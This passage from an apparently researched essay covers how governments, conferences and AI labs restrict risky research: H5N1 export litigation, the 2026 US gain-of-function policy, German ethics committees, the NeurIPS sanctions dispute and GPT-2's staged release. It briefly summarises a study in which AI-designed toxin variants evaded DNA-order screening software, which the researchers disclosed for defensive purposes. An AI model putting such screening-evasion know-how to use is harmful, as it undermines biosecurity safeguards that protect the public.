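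On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland in Haarlem ruled for the government. It found that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. The judges held that exceptions to export controls must be read strictly, or the controls would lose their effect, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. They also relied on a 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution that requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

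The judges had good reason to refuse to let researchers exempt themselves, since anyone could then avoid the controls by calling a project basic research. Their idea of a practical goal is harder to defend. In many experiments, researchers try to make something happen to find out whether it can. Fouchier wanted to know whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and he produced the altered virus to find out. If producing the thing under study counts as a practical aim, the exemption covers little laboratory work beyond observation.

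The exemption for public information might not have helped him either. The NSABB noted that both groups had used well-known techniques, but neither had published its findings. The American government had made a similar argument about Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, which drew on public sources but combined them into an account that was not already public.

Fouchier would probably have won under the American exemption for fundamental research, which depends on whether such results are normally published. The EU rule depends on the work's purpose, which is much easier to dispute, particularly in fields where researchers must promise useful results to get a grant. Van der Bruggen wondered whether purely fundamental research still existed in the life sciences.

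### The appeal

Erasmus appealed, and in the summer of 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment. Van der Bruggen's slides give the date as 22 June and Arms Control Law gives 15 July. The judges held that Erasmus had no case because it had already received the licence, and that the lower court should never have ruled on the dispute. They did not decide whether the paper was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

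The appeal ruling annulled the only judgment in the Dutch government's favour and did not replace it with another. Dutch officials nevertheless took the outcome as support for their approach, according to Arms Control Law. Van der Bruggen said the common view afterwards was that scientists still needed a licence, as in 2011. A researcher who disagreed would have to go to court before applying, or apply and be refused.

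That is little help to someone with a finished paper. A lawsuit can take years, and another group may publish the same result in the meantime. Publishing without a licence and challenging the requirement afterwards risks prosecution. Most researchers would therefore apply for the licence, and if they got it, they would lose the right to challenge the requirement. Bernstein's encryption case had ended in much the same way.

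What else needed a licence also remained unclear. As far as van der Bruggen knew, neither Dutch court had dealt with journals published inside the EU. The same reasoning could extend to conference talks and e-mails, and he thought it would be rather ridiculous to take an export licence to a conference. Fouchier had stopped discussing the contested details while the dispute continued.

### Advice and trade law compared

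The NSABB had no power over the authors, but its advice held up both papers for five months, from 21 November to 20 April. The Dutch government could have had Fouchier prosecuted, but it granted the licence within eight days of his application. It moved so quickly mainly because the NSABB had already examined the science. Without that advice, Bleker's ministry would have had to judge the paper itself or find its own experts.

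The American process made it easier to correct a mistake. The authors could explain their results, revise the manuscripts and persuade board members to change their minds, and the board published the dissenters' reasons as well as its own. But the authors had no decision to appeal, and less cooperative authors could have ignored the board. In the Netherlands, Fouchier could lodge an objection and go to court, although the court eventually declined to answer his question. Bleker did not explain in his letter granting the licence how he had weighed the risks against the benefits.

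Trade law also depends on lists, and officials could act because H5N1 was on one. Ormel pointed out that scientists would soon be able to design new viruses that were on no list, so the Dutch rules might miss something worse. The NSABB, by contrast, could consider any biological research sent to it.

Both governments intervened only when the papers were ready to print. In October 2015, Dutch ministers acknowledged in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015) that an export licence was the only legal means of preventing publication and that it came too late for an early assessment of risk. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed an independent advisory committee that researchers could consult from the start of a project. The ministers saw no added value in a new body and preferred that researchers ask their own institutions, a government biosecurity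 office, or the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which handled export controls. According to van der Bruggen, the academy regretted that choice because the government offices were not independent and misuse of research is a wider problem than exports.

### After publication

There is no public record of anyone using either paper to cause harm. This fits the majority's view that the papers would not be immediately useful to an attacker, but it does not prove it. Few people have the skill and equipment to attempt such work, and a failed attempt might never become known. In March 2012, before the journals published the papers, the Dutch justice minister, Ivo Opstelten, told MPs that a terrorist group was unlikely to be able to make such a weapon with the knowledge then available.

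The benefits are easier to see but also hard to measure. Laboratories that monitor bird flu have since checked wild H5N1 viruses for changes like those in the two papers, as the majority had hoped. It is much harder to show that these checks prevented an outbreak or led to a better vaccine, and the dissenters had doubted that they would do so soon.

After 2012, scientists argued less about whether terrorists might copy the experiments and more about whether a virus might escape from a laboratory. Withholding publication would not prevent an escape. In 2014, after several lapses at American federal laboratories, the White House suspended new grants for some of this research. The government was now deciding whether to fund experiments instead of whether their results should be published.

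## Research review committees in the United States and Germany

In the H5N1 dispute, governments first considered publication when the papers were ready to print. The United States and Germany have since relied on committees that review risky projects earlier, usually inside the university proposing the work. The American government writes the rules for these committees and enforces them through research grants. In Germany, the national Ethics Council proposed a commission established by law, but the research organisations set up their own committees instead.

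### From a list of pathogens to a ban

On 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB began its second meeting on the bird flu papers, the US government told its funding agencies to check their projects for dual-use risks. The agencies had to identify projects that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and might have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A 2014 policy required institutions with federally funded work on the listed agents to do the first review. Each had to set up an institutional review entity, a committee that decides whether a project is risky and drafts a plan to reduce the danger. Guidance in 2017 added a review by the funding department for experiments expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous.

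The government asked for comments on these rules in September 2023, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) was among those that replied. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the rules into one policy with a longer list of pathogens, effective 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a replacement for the 2024 policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new properties or strengthen existing ones.

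The replacement came more than ten months late. In the policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, research on a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function research if it aims at, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules);
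- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, or better able to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

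These outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such experiments, traces most of them to a 2004 report by the National Academies (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). But the government has dropped the list of pathogens, so work on any microbe can now qualify. Under the older policies, a project that qualified went through extra review and could still receive money, but now no federal agency may fund it.

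### How a committee screens a project

A university scientist who wants a federal grant to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug, for example, must first attest in writing whether the work meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, or of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Resistance to treatment is the third outcome on the definition's list, so she will probably answer that the work might qualify.

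The project then goes to the institutional review entity, a committee that must have at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest with it. The government encourages universities to add people from the local community. The committee and the scientist must finish a first analysis of risks and benefits before the university submits the proposal. A designated university official also certifies that the application is accurate.

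The agency also checks projects itself, looking for risky ones that universities have missed. If it is considering the tuberculosis project for funding, it asks for a full assessment of risks and benefits and a risk mitigation plan, and passes both to a new national board. The policy calls this board an independent third-party review body. It is independent of the universities, but it has little independence from the government, because federal funding agencies set it up and its members may include officials. The board should recommend within 90 days whether the project can go ahead, or within 30 days in a public-health emergency or where national security requires it.

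The mitigation plan must change a forbidden experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research, because better locks or air filters cannot make the experiment acceptable. For instance, the laboratory might study resistant bacteria that doctors have already found in patients instead of creating new ones.

If the laboratory gets the grant, the review entity checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan. A scientist who comes to think the work may meet the definition of dangerous research must stop it immediately and tell the committee and the agency within 24 hours.

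The hardest judgement is distinguishing "dangerous" research, which the government will not fund, from "potential" dangerous research, which it may fund. Research is potentially dangerous if experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy defines, and dangerous if the risk is "substantial", which the policy does not define. Mondaq's law firm article *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* advises universities to prepare procedures they can defend for telling the two apart. Scientists on projects that the national board has not reviewed must apply an even vaguer test and halt work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research.

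### Penalties and private money

A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding at once and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole university. It can punish deliberately false attestations and also failures to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody planned, so a laboratory could lose its grants over an honest mistake.

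Universities can also be liable under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. Each award must contain a clause confirming that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. The clause makes it easier to argue that a university whose certificate was false obtained its money by fraud. Courts can award three times the government's loss for such fraud. The national board may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work was not risky.

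The ban covers only federal money. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation, and a working group is to consider rules for privately funded work. A university that receives federal life-science grants must also look for risky projects paid for by other funders and report them every year to its main federal funder. A company with no federal grants is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, though a refusal may count against it if it later applies for federal money. Because universities depend on grants, the threat is strongest against them and weak against a rich private laboratory.

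The ban also excludes purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. Researchers may use software to design a new virus, and the review begins when somebody proposes to make it. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

### What is in force in December 2026

The July policy has formally replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but much of the system for carrying it out is still missing. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to create the national board. The deadline for their guidance to universities is unclear because the policy gives 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in its implementation section. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. Universities have until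 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

A week after the November date, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still classed the policy as a future change and showed no NIH guidance for it. The projects that NIH had flagged since May 2025 remained paused. They can move into the new review only when the guidance and the national board are both in place. Until then, the suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 still applies to them.

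NIH had applied that order by ending support for dangerous gain-of-function projects by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspending support for other such projects, according to the University of Maine's summary for its staff. The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and is therefore unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Officials also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

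NIH is rewriting its general laboratory safety rules. Its draft *Request for Comment* (2026), which was open for comment until 19 October, proposes extending the rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards and strengthening universities' existing biosafety committees. If the changes are adopted, a laboratory working with a dangerous microbe may have to satisfy two local committees, one that reviews containment and another that considers whether the experiment should take place.

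### Publication and the preprint plan

The July policy does not require an official to approve papers. The health department's preparedness office states that the policy is "not intended to impede" researchers in conducting or publishing basic or applied work (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). But the government can influence publication before the experiment begins through the mitigation plan, which can include telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript and other "information sharing management". Once the university accepts the grant, these safeguards become conditions of funding.

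When authors submit a paper, the journal may ask them to identify its sensitive details in the cover letter. If it does, they must also describe their precautions, any conditions on the grant and the status of the committee's review. The government suggests that editors consider a stricter review than usual for such papers. Universities must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

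It is uncertain how far an agency could go with such conditions. Under Reagan's Directive 189, an agency may restrict the reporting of unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for it. A university that let an agency block a paper on security grounds might also lose its exemption from export controls for those results.

NIH now also wants its researchers to publish earlier. On 3 December 2026 its director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced a plan to make them post their results as preprints, papers put online before peer review. He argued that many manuscripts appear late or never, so the public waits for findings it has paid for and other scientists cannot check them. *NIH Plans to Require Grantees to Publish Preprints of Findings* (Quinn, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that authors would have to post their preprints by the time they submit to a journal. NIH has not yet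 released the draft for public comment.

The two plans conflict over timing. If authors must post a paper by the day they submit it, an editor's stricter review comes too late to keep anything from the public. In 2011 the NSABB could recommend cuts to Fouchier's manuscript because the only outsiders who had it were the journal and its reviewers. Under the reported preprint rule, the manuscript would have been online before the board met. Preprint servers such as bioRxiv do some screening for dangerous material, but they are built for speed and lack the time and classified briefings that the NSABB had.

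The plans could work together if the preprint rule exempted projects under a mitigation plan or let the review entity clear the manuscript first. Either change would cover the projects a committee already knows about. A surprising result from a project that everyone considered harmless is harder to handle. The scientist is supposed to stop and report it, but if she does not see the danger, the next people who might notice it are the journal editor and referees, and the paper would already be public by the time they read it.

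### The dispute over the American rules

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya describes the July policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also approves of the move away from lists, because no list can anticipate everything that biologists will be able to make. The Dutch MP Henk Jan Ormel had pointed out the same weakness in the export rules.

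Without the old lists, where scientists could look up a pathogen, however, it is harder to know in advance what the rules cover. ASPR presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of this research, disagrees. 虎嗅网 quotes him as saying that the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice. Other scientists complained that its wording on weighing risks against benefits is too general for researchers to tell beforehand whether an experiment is allowed.

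The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) also supports oversight but considers the definitions too broad. ASM (2026) warned that shutting down research in these categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer that the government fund safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. His proposal addresses accidents but not the misuse of a published method.

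Universities will do most of the work. They have to check all their life-science research against the definitions, train researchers every year and keep records for audits. One section of the policy requires a review entity only at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous work, but another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. If the second section applies, a small college that studies plant genetics would need a five-person committee with nothing to review. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

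Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Little public evidence supports this, and the policy expressly allows work on vaccines and other countermeasures. But it could plausibly have that effect, because a young scientist who could lose five years of funding for misjudging a definition has good reason to choose another subject. The national board's annual reports will not show how often this happens, since they cover only the proposals the board receives.

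Defenders of outside review usually argue that universities cannot be trusted to judge projects that bring them income. Federal grants pay for salaries and laboratories and contribute to general running costs, so a university loses money when its committee stops a project. The conflict-of-interest rule keeps a scientist from reviewing her own experiment, but the other members still work for the same university. The national board and the audits exist partly to correct for this. However, the new penalties may also give universities a financial reason to reject projects, since wrongly approving one could put all their federal life-science grants at risk, while wrongly rejecting one loses them a single grant.

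### The German committees

After the H5N1 dispute, the German government asked the Ethics Council, an independent body that advises it and parliament, whether existing rules on dangerous biology were enough. In May 2014 the council concluded that they were not. It proposed a legal definition of the most worrying dual-use research and a central commission, set up by law, that scientists would have to consult before starting such work. The commission would include people from outside biology. The council also called for a national code of conduct and said funders should support only researchers who committed to it.

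The main scientific organisations preferred to keep control. Within weeks, the DFG, Germany's largest funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, published recommendations arguing that legal rules can deal with these risks only to a limited extent, because research changes quickly and its results are hard to predict. They said that scientists know the work best and should take responsibility for it beyond what the law requires. Germany's constitution strongly protects freedom of research, which helped their case against a compulsory commission.

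The DFG and the Leopoldina asked universities and institutes to set up local committees for the ethics of security-relevant research, known by the German initials KEF. Researchers can consult their committee if they are worried about their own project or someone else's. The committee may advise changing the experiment, delaying publication, leaving out details or, in rare cases, giving up the project. A joint committee of the two organisations supports the local ones and follows their work. Parliament has not created the statutory commission.

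A KEF's opinion is advisory and has no legal force of its own. DFG does ask applicants to address serious risks of misuse in their proposals, so funding plays some part in Germany too. But scientists largely run DFG, although the federal and state governments fund it, and Germany has nothing like the American five-year ban. A German researcher therefore risks little by asking for advice, which may make her more willing to raise a doubt early. The scheme is weakest when a researcher has no doubts or doesn't want to hear the committee's opinion.

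Self-interest is also a greater concern in Germany. The KEF and the American review entity both belong to the institution that will receive the grant, but no national board checks the KEF's judgement. The Ethics Council's commission would have provided that check, but as a central body handling every serious case, it might have known less about the work than the people doing it.

The German committees can consider research in more fields than the American ones. The American policy applies to biology, while the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, wrote their recommendations for every field, including computer science. If researchers at a German university built an AI model that could attack water-treatment plants, they could ask the university's committee on the ethics of security-relevant research (KEF) whether to publish the code or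 release the model's weights. An American institutional review entity would have no duty to consider the project.

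## Sanctions law and the NeurIPS conference

The American and German review committees judge a project by the harm it might do. Economic sanctions instead restrict dealings with particular people, organisations or countries, so they can keep a researcher out of a journal or conference because of his employer. In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, announced a rule of this kind and withdrew most of it four days later.

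AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where referees review the papers as they would for a journal. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025. The 2026 conference was to take place mainly in Sydney, but American law applied because a non-profit foundation in California runs NeurIPS.

### Four days in March

On Monday 23 March the organisers published a handbook for authors and reviewers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reproduces the original text. The organisers wrote that American law prohibited them from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. They said they were therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". They linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions.

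On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, a society of computer scientists, asked Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott on Thursday.

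Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had no connection with a listed institution but refused to referee that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference. It also said papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 would not count as research achievements in its funding programmes, Reuters reported.

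NeurIPS soon apologised. The organisers admitted linking to a tool that covered far more restrictions than they had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers (NeurIPS (2026)). They changed the link and limited the rule to one sanctions list. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that earlier NeurIPS restrictions had covered only that list.

### What the lists forbid

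The remaining restriction concerns **Specially Designated Nationals** (SDNs), the people and organisations under the Treasury's strictest sanctions. Their assets in the United States are frozen, and Americans may not do business with them or provide services to them. The Treasury often uses the SDN list against militants and drug traffickers, but the list also includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026).

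OFAC's search tool also covers a list of Chinese military-industrial companies, including the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. This list only forbids Americans from trading in the companies' securities. It is separate from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which affects research funding. By linking to the whole tool, the organisers in effect treated this securities ban as a ban on reviewing papers by SMIC's engineers.

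The Commerce Department maintains the **Entity List**. Exporters need a licence to send listed organisations goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. Huawei, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology are also on this list. Inclusion does not stop Americans from reading these organisations' papers, and published research is generally outside the export rules.

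The Treasury's tool does not search the Entity List, but the organisers had mentioned "trade restrictions" as well as sanctions, so researchers at the two universities could reasonably have wondered whether the rule applied to them. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) named both universities among the institutions under various American sanctions.

The first rule could also have affected people at unlisted institutions. The Wire China interpreted it as also excluding listed companies' collaborators, so a university professor with a co-author at Megvii, a Chinese AI company in the database, might have had to drop that co-author or submit elsewhere.

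The corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* excludes SDNs and anyone the organisers reasonably believe "represents or is affiliated with an SDN", but it does not define "affiliated". The Treasury automatically extends its restrictions to companies at least half owned by SDNs, but a research partner or former employee might also count as affiliated in the ordinary sense. The organisers also mistakenly place OFAC in the State Department, even though they had just corrected the text on legal grounds.

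### Why peer review might be a service

American sanctions can prohibit services even when nobody pays for them. A referee does skilled work that may improve a paper, an editor may improve it further, and a publisher finds readers for it. If the author is under sanctions, these activities can look like prohibited services.

The main argument against this reading is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which prevents the President from using his main sanctions powers to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. An American bookshop can therefore sell a book published in Iran. But OFAC has held that the exemption covers only finished works, not "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement". Journals and conferences usually receive a paper while its author can still change it, so OFAC's interpretation leaves room to regulate what referees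 and editors do.

The IEEE, the engineers' association that had ignored the 1977 warning about its cryptography symposium, was more cautious about the embargoes on Iran and other countries. It stopped editing papers by members in those countries and blocked their online access to its journals, according to CAUT's *New U.S. Treasury Department Rules Cast Chill over Scientific Publishing*. It also asked OFAC what the law allowed.

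On 30 September 2003 OFAC answered that Americans needed a licence to edit manuscripts from Iran if the editing might substantively alter or enhance them. Its examples, in an extract published by Suber (2003), included reordering sentences and correcting grammar. The American Historical Association warned that violators could face fines of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer and IEEE member, complained that OFAC was requiring a licence for what every journal did. Representative Howard Berman, who had written the exemption, called the interpretation "patently absurd".

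IEEE Spectrum's *Will US Sanctions Have Chilling Effect on Scholarly Publishing* reported that the IEEE's president, Michael Adler, was somewhat encouraged by the ruling because the organisation could now apply for a licence. Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off from Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* reported that most other publishers maintained that the government had no power over editing. By asking for permission, the IEEE had prompted a written prohibition that the other publishers now had to worry about.

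OFAC backed down in stages. On 2 April 2004 it told the IEEE that ordinary peer review and copy-editing needed no licence (OFAC (2004)). Referees could point out errors, ask for more data and suggest cuts, because the author decided whether to make the changes. OFAC would still treat collaboration that amounted to co-authorship as a prohibited service. In July it allowed newspapers to edit articles from embargoed countries for content as well as grammar (OFAC (2004)).

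Authors and publishers had meanwhile sued. On 15 December 2004 OFAC issued a broader ruling that allowed normal publishing activities with private citizens in Cuba, Iran and Sudan, according to Physics Today's *Publishing Restrictions Eased, but Not Rescinded* (2005). The Scientist's *OFAC reverses embargo ruling* described the ruling as reversing almost all the 2003 prohibitions.

These rulings cast doubt even on the narrower NeurIPS rule. In the last paragraph of the April letter, OFAC allowed the IEEE to review and edit articles "from an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", a phrase that could describe an SDN. But OFAC was answering one publisher about sanctions on four countries and did not discuss the SDN list. It also did not consider conferences, which may charge authors for registration and give them a platform as well as publish their papers.

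*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that in a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public event was not necessarily a prohibited service, but attached conditions such as no payments and no technical assistance. No court has decided whether refereeing an SDN's paper is a service. The organisers therefore had some reason to be careful about SDNs, but they presented an unsettled reading of the law as a strict prohibition.

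### Huawei's referees in 2019

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and the IEEE stopped using Huawei employees as referees and editors, though they could still submit papers. Referees see technical work before the public does, so the IEEE was concerned that sending a manuscript to a Huawei engineer might count as supplying technology to Huawei under export controls.

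The China Computer Federation protested then too. The IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified how its rules applied to publishing. The Star attributed the reversal to Chinese opposition. The two explanations are compatible, since the protests gave the IEEE a reason to seek an answer quickly and the department's answer made it safe to lift the restriction.

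OFAC gave NeurIPS no similar public clarification in 2026. The conference's corrected policy is based on the foundation's own interpretation of the law, and the foundation's lawyers could become more cautious again if the Treasury enforced sanctions more strictly.

### Who wrote the paper

In the disputes over Morland's article and Fouchier's manuscript, officials or their advisers had to judge what readers could do with the information. Conference organisers can apply a sanctions list without reading the paper. The first NeurIPS rule would have barred a Huawei engineer from submitting a harmless paper on recognising speech in a noisy room. But it would have let a researcher at an unlisted university submit one on software that attacks water-treatment plants, although the conference's separate ethics rules might have stopped it.

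Excluding the Huawei paper from a conference would not have kept it secret either, because the engineer could have posted it online the same day. He would have lost the referees' comments, the chance to present his work and the credit for an accepted paper.

This makes a sanctions list a poor way to contain a dangerous finding. It can instead put pressure on an organisation by cutting it off from American money, goods and services. Companies use NeurIPS to recruit researchers, so a government might want to keep a hostile country's arms suppliers away even if their papers are harmless. But that is a foreign policy decision, and the Treasury had restricted only Huawei's securities.

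### Restrictions that nobody ordered

No official is publicly known to have asked NeurIPS to exclude Huawei or SMIC, but the organisers' error fits the incentives they faced. The foundation might be fined or prosecuted for reviewing a prohibited paper, while excluding too many authors would mostly harm those authors. A lawyer who has to protect the foundation will naturally prefer to exclude too many.

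Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should have said whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption. That would have shown researchers how much of the rule came from the government. But the IEEE's experience in 2003 gives institutions a reason not to ask, because an official may reply with a stricter rule than anyone was following.

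The affected researchers also had little legal recourse. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private foundations, which are generally free to refuse a paper. Publishers could sue OFAC in 2004 because it had issued rulings they could challenge, but in 2026 the Treasury had made no decision about NeurIPS.

Chinese researchers could instead threaten to stay away, and NeurIPS depends heavily on them. It used more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025, and losing many of them would have made it hard to assess the remaining papers. Estimates of China's share of the papers conflict. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions at roughly 12 to 15 percent of accepted papers, while The Wire China cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in 2025. The analysts may have counted affiliations differently, but either estimate would worry an organiser. Researchers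 from a smaller country under sanctions would have had much less bargaining power.

The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its measures in place after the apology. CAST's evaluations can affect researchers' careers, although it is not a government department and its announcements are not legal orders. One Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years said that many colleagues would not submit, because publishing at NeurIPS might now look "politically incorrect" at home. CAST and other national scientific bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive.

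## How AI laboratories and journals restrict their own publications

The NeurIPS sanctions rule excluded authors because of their employers. AI companies, conferences and journals also restrict papers because of their content, though usually no law requires them to.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose continuations of a text could pass for human writing. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce false news, spam and impersonations. It published a paper on the model and released the smallest of four versions, but withheld the training code, the data and the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Some researchers complained that they could not check the results, and others suspected that the company was seeking publicity.

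OpenAI released a second version in May and a third in August, while outside groups studied the risks. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a survey at Cornell University, readers rated the largest version's output only slightly more credible than the third version's, which made releasing the largest version seem less risky. OpenAI released it in November, nine months after the announcement, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

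By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, withholding it achieved little. In August two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy, which they trained for about $50,000, and other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models and said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case of staged release. The delay gave researchers time to work on tools for detecting machine-written text. Whether it prevented any harm is less clear, because people might have found little use for GPT-2 even if OpenAI had released everything in February.

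### Conference ethics review

The three leading machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Under their 2025 rules, a referee or the area chair supervising the referees could flag a paper for ethical concerns. Reviewers with ethics expertise then read the paper and advised the programme chairs, who made the final decision. The chairs could ask for changes or reject a paper even if the science was sound.

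NeurIPS also asked authors in a checklist whether they had described safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection. ICML required a statement on the work's likely impact, but supplied a stock sentence for authors who thought they had nothing particular to report.

If a referee flagged the water-plant paper, the ethics reviewers might advise the authors to warn the software's makers first or keep the model weights private. By then the paper might already be online, since many AI researchers post their work before a conference decides whether to accept it.

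Conferences rarely reject papers on ethical grounds. In 2020, the first year of ethics review at NeurIPS, organisers reported four such rejections out of more than 9,000 submissions and did not name the papers. Ethics reviewers also consider privacy, consent and bias, so these four rejections may not have involved dangerous findings. No major AI conference appears to have announced that it rejected an otherwise sound paper solely because publishing it would be dangerous.

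Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics statements and similar documents cannot prevent military misuse because nobody involved has the authority to stop a project. They propose committees with a binding veto, including members of the communities most at risk. They illustrate this with a simple model in which responsibility is spread over *n* people or institutions, each with a probability α of coordinating with the others. The enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, which is about 13 percent for six actors when α is 0.95. They set the share at 100 percent with a veto, so they assume the improvement the model is meant to demonstrate. The veto would cover the transfer and use of research but not its publication, although they mention that institutions could delay publication.

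### Managed access to protein designs

In October 2025 *Science* published a study led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft on the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA use software to check whether an order could produce a toxin or another dangerous protein. Working only on computers, the team found that AI-designed variants of such proteins could escape detection. Before publishing, they told the software's developers and helped them improve it, though the improved software still missed some variants.

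The authors published their main findings but withheld the protein designs and some of the code. Access to this material is managed by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and, at the top, the software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts decide whether the request is legitimate. Successful applicants sign an agreement, with confidentiality terms where necessary, before receiving the material.

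Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the service indefinitely. Under the plan, IBBIS can lift restrictions that are no longer needed, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

During the H5N1 dispute, redaction was impractical partly because nobody had a system for sharing the withheld details. Microsoft's team and *Science* set one up before publication. Their task was easier because the main users of the protein data are people who build or test screening software, whereas health officials in many countries had a claim to the flu results.

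The arrangement still depends on trust. A vetted user could leak the data, and one of the paper's co-authors worked at IBBIS, so the organisation that vets applicants is not entirely separate from the team that restricted the data. Sending some of the restricted material abroad might also require an American export licence, as with withheld model weights.

### Google DeepMind's delays

Companies can also delay papers to protect their business. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made its internal review stricter and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The newspaper relied on current and former staff, who said the company did not want to help competitors.

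One anonymous source said DeepMind had blocked a paper on a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave affected firms time to fix the flaws before publication. Such a delay can protect users, but outsiders had only these conflicting anonymous accounts to judge whether that was DeepMind's reason.

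### OpenAI's mathematical results

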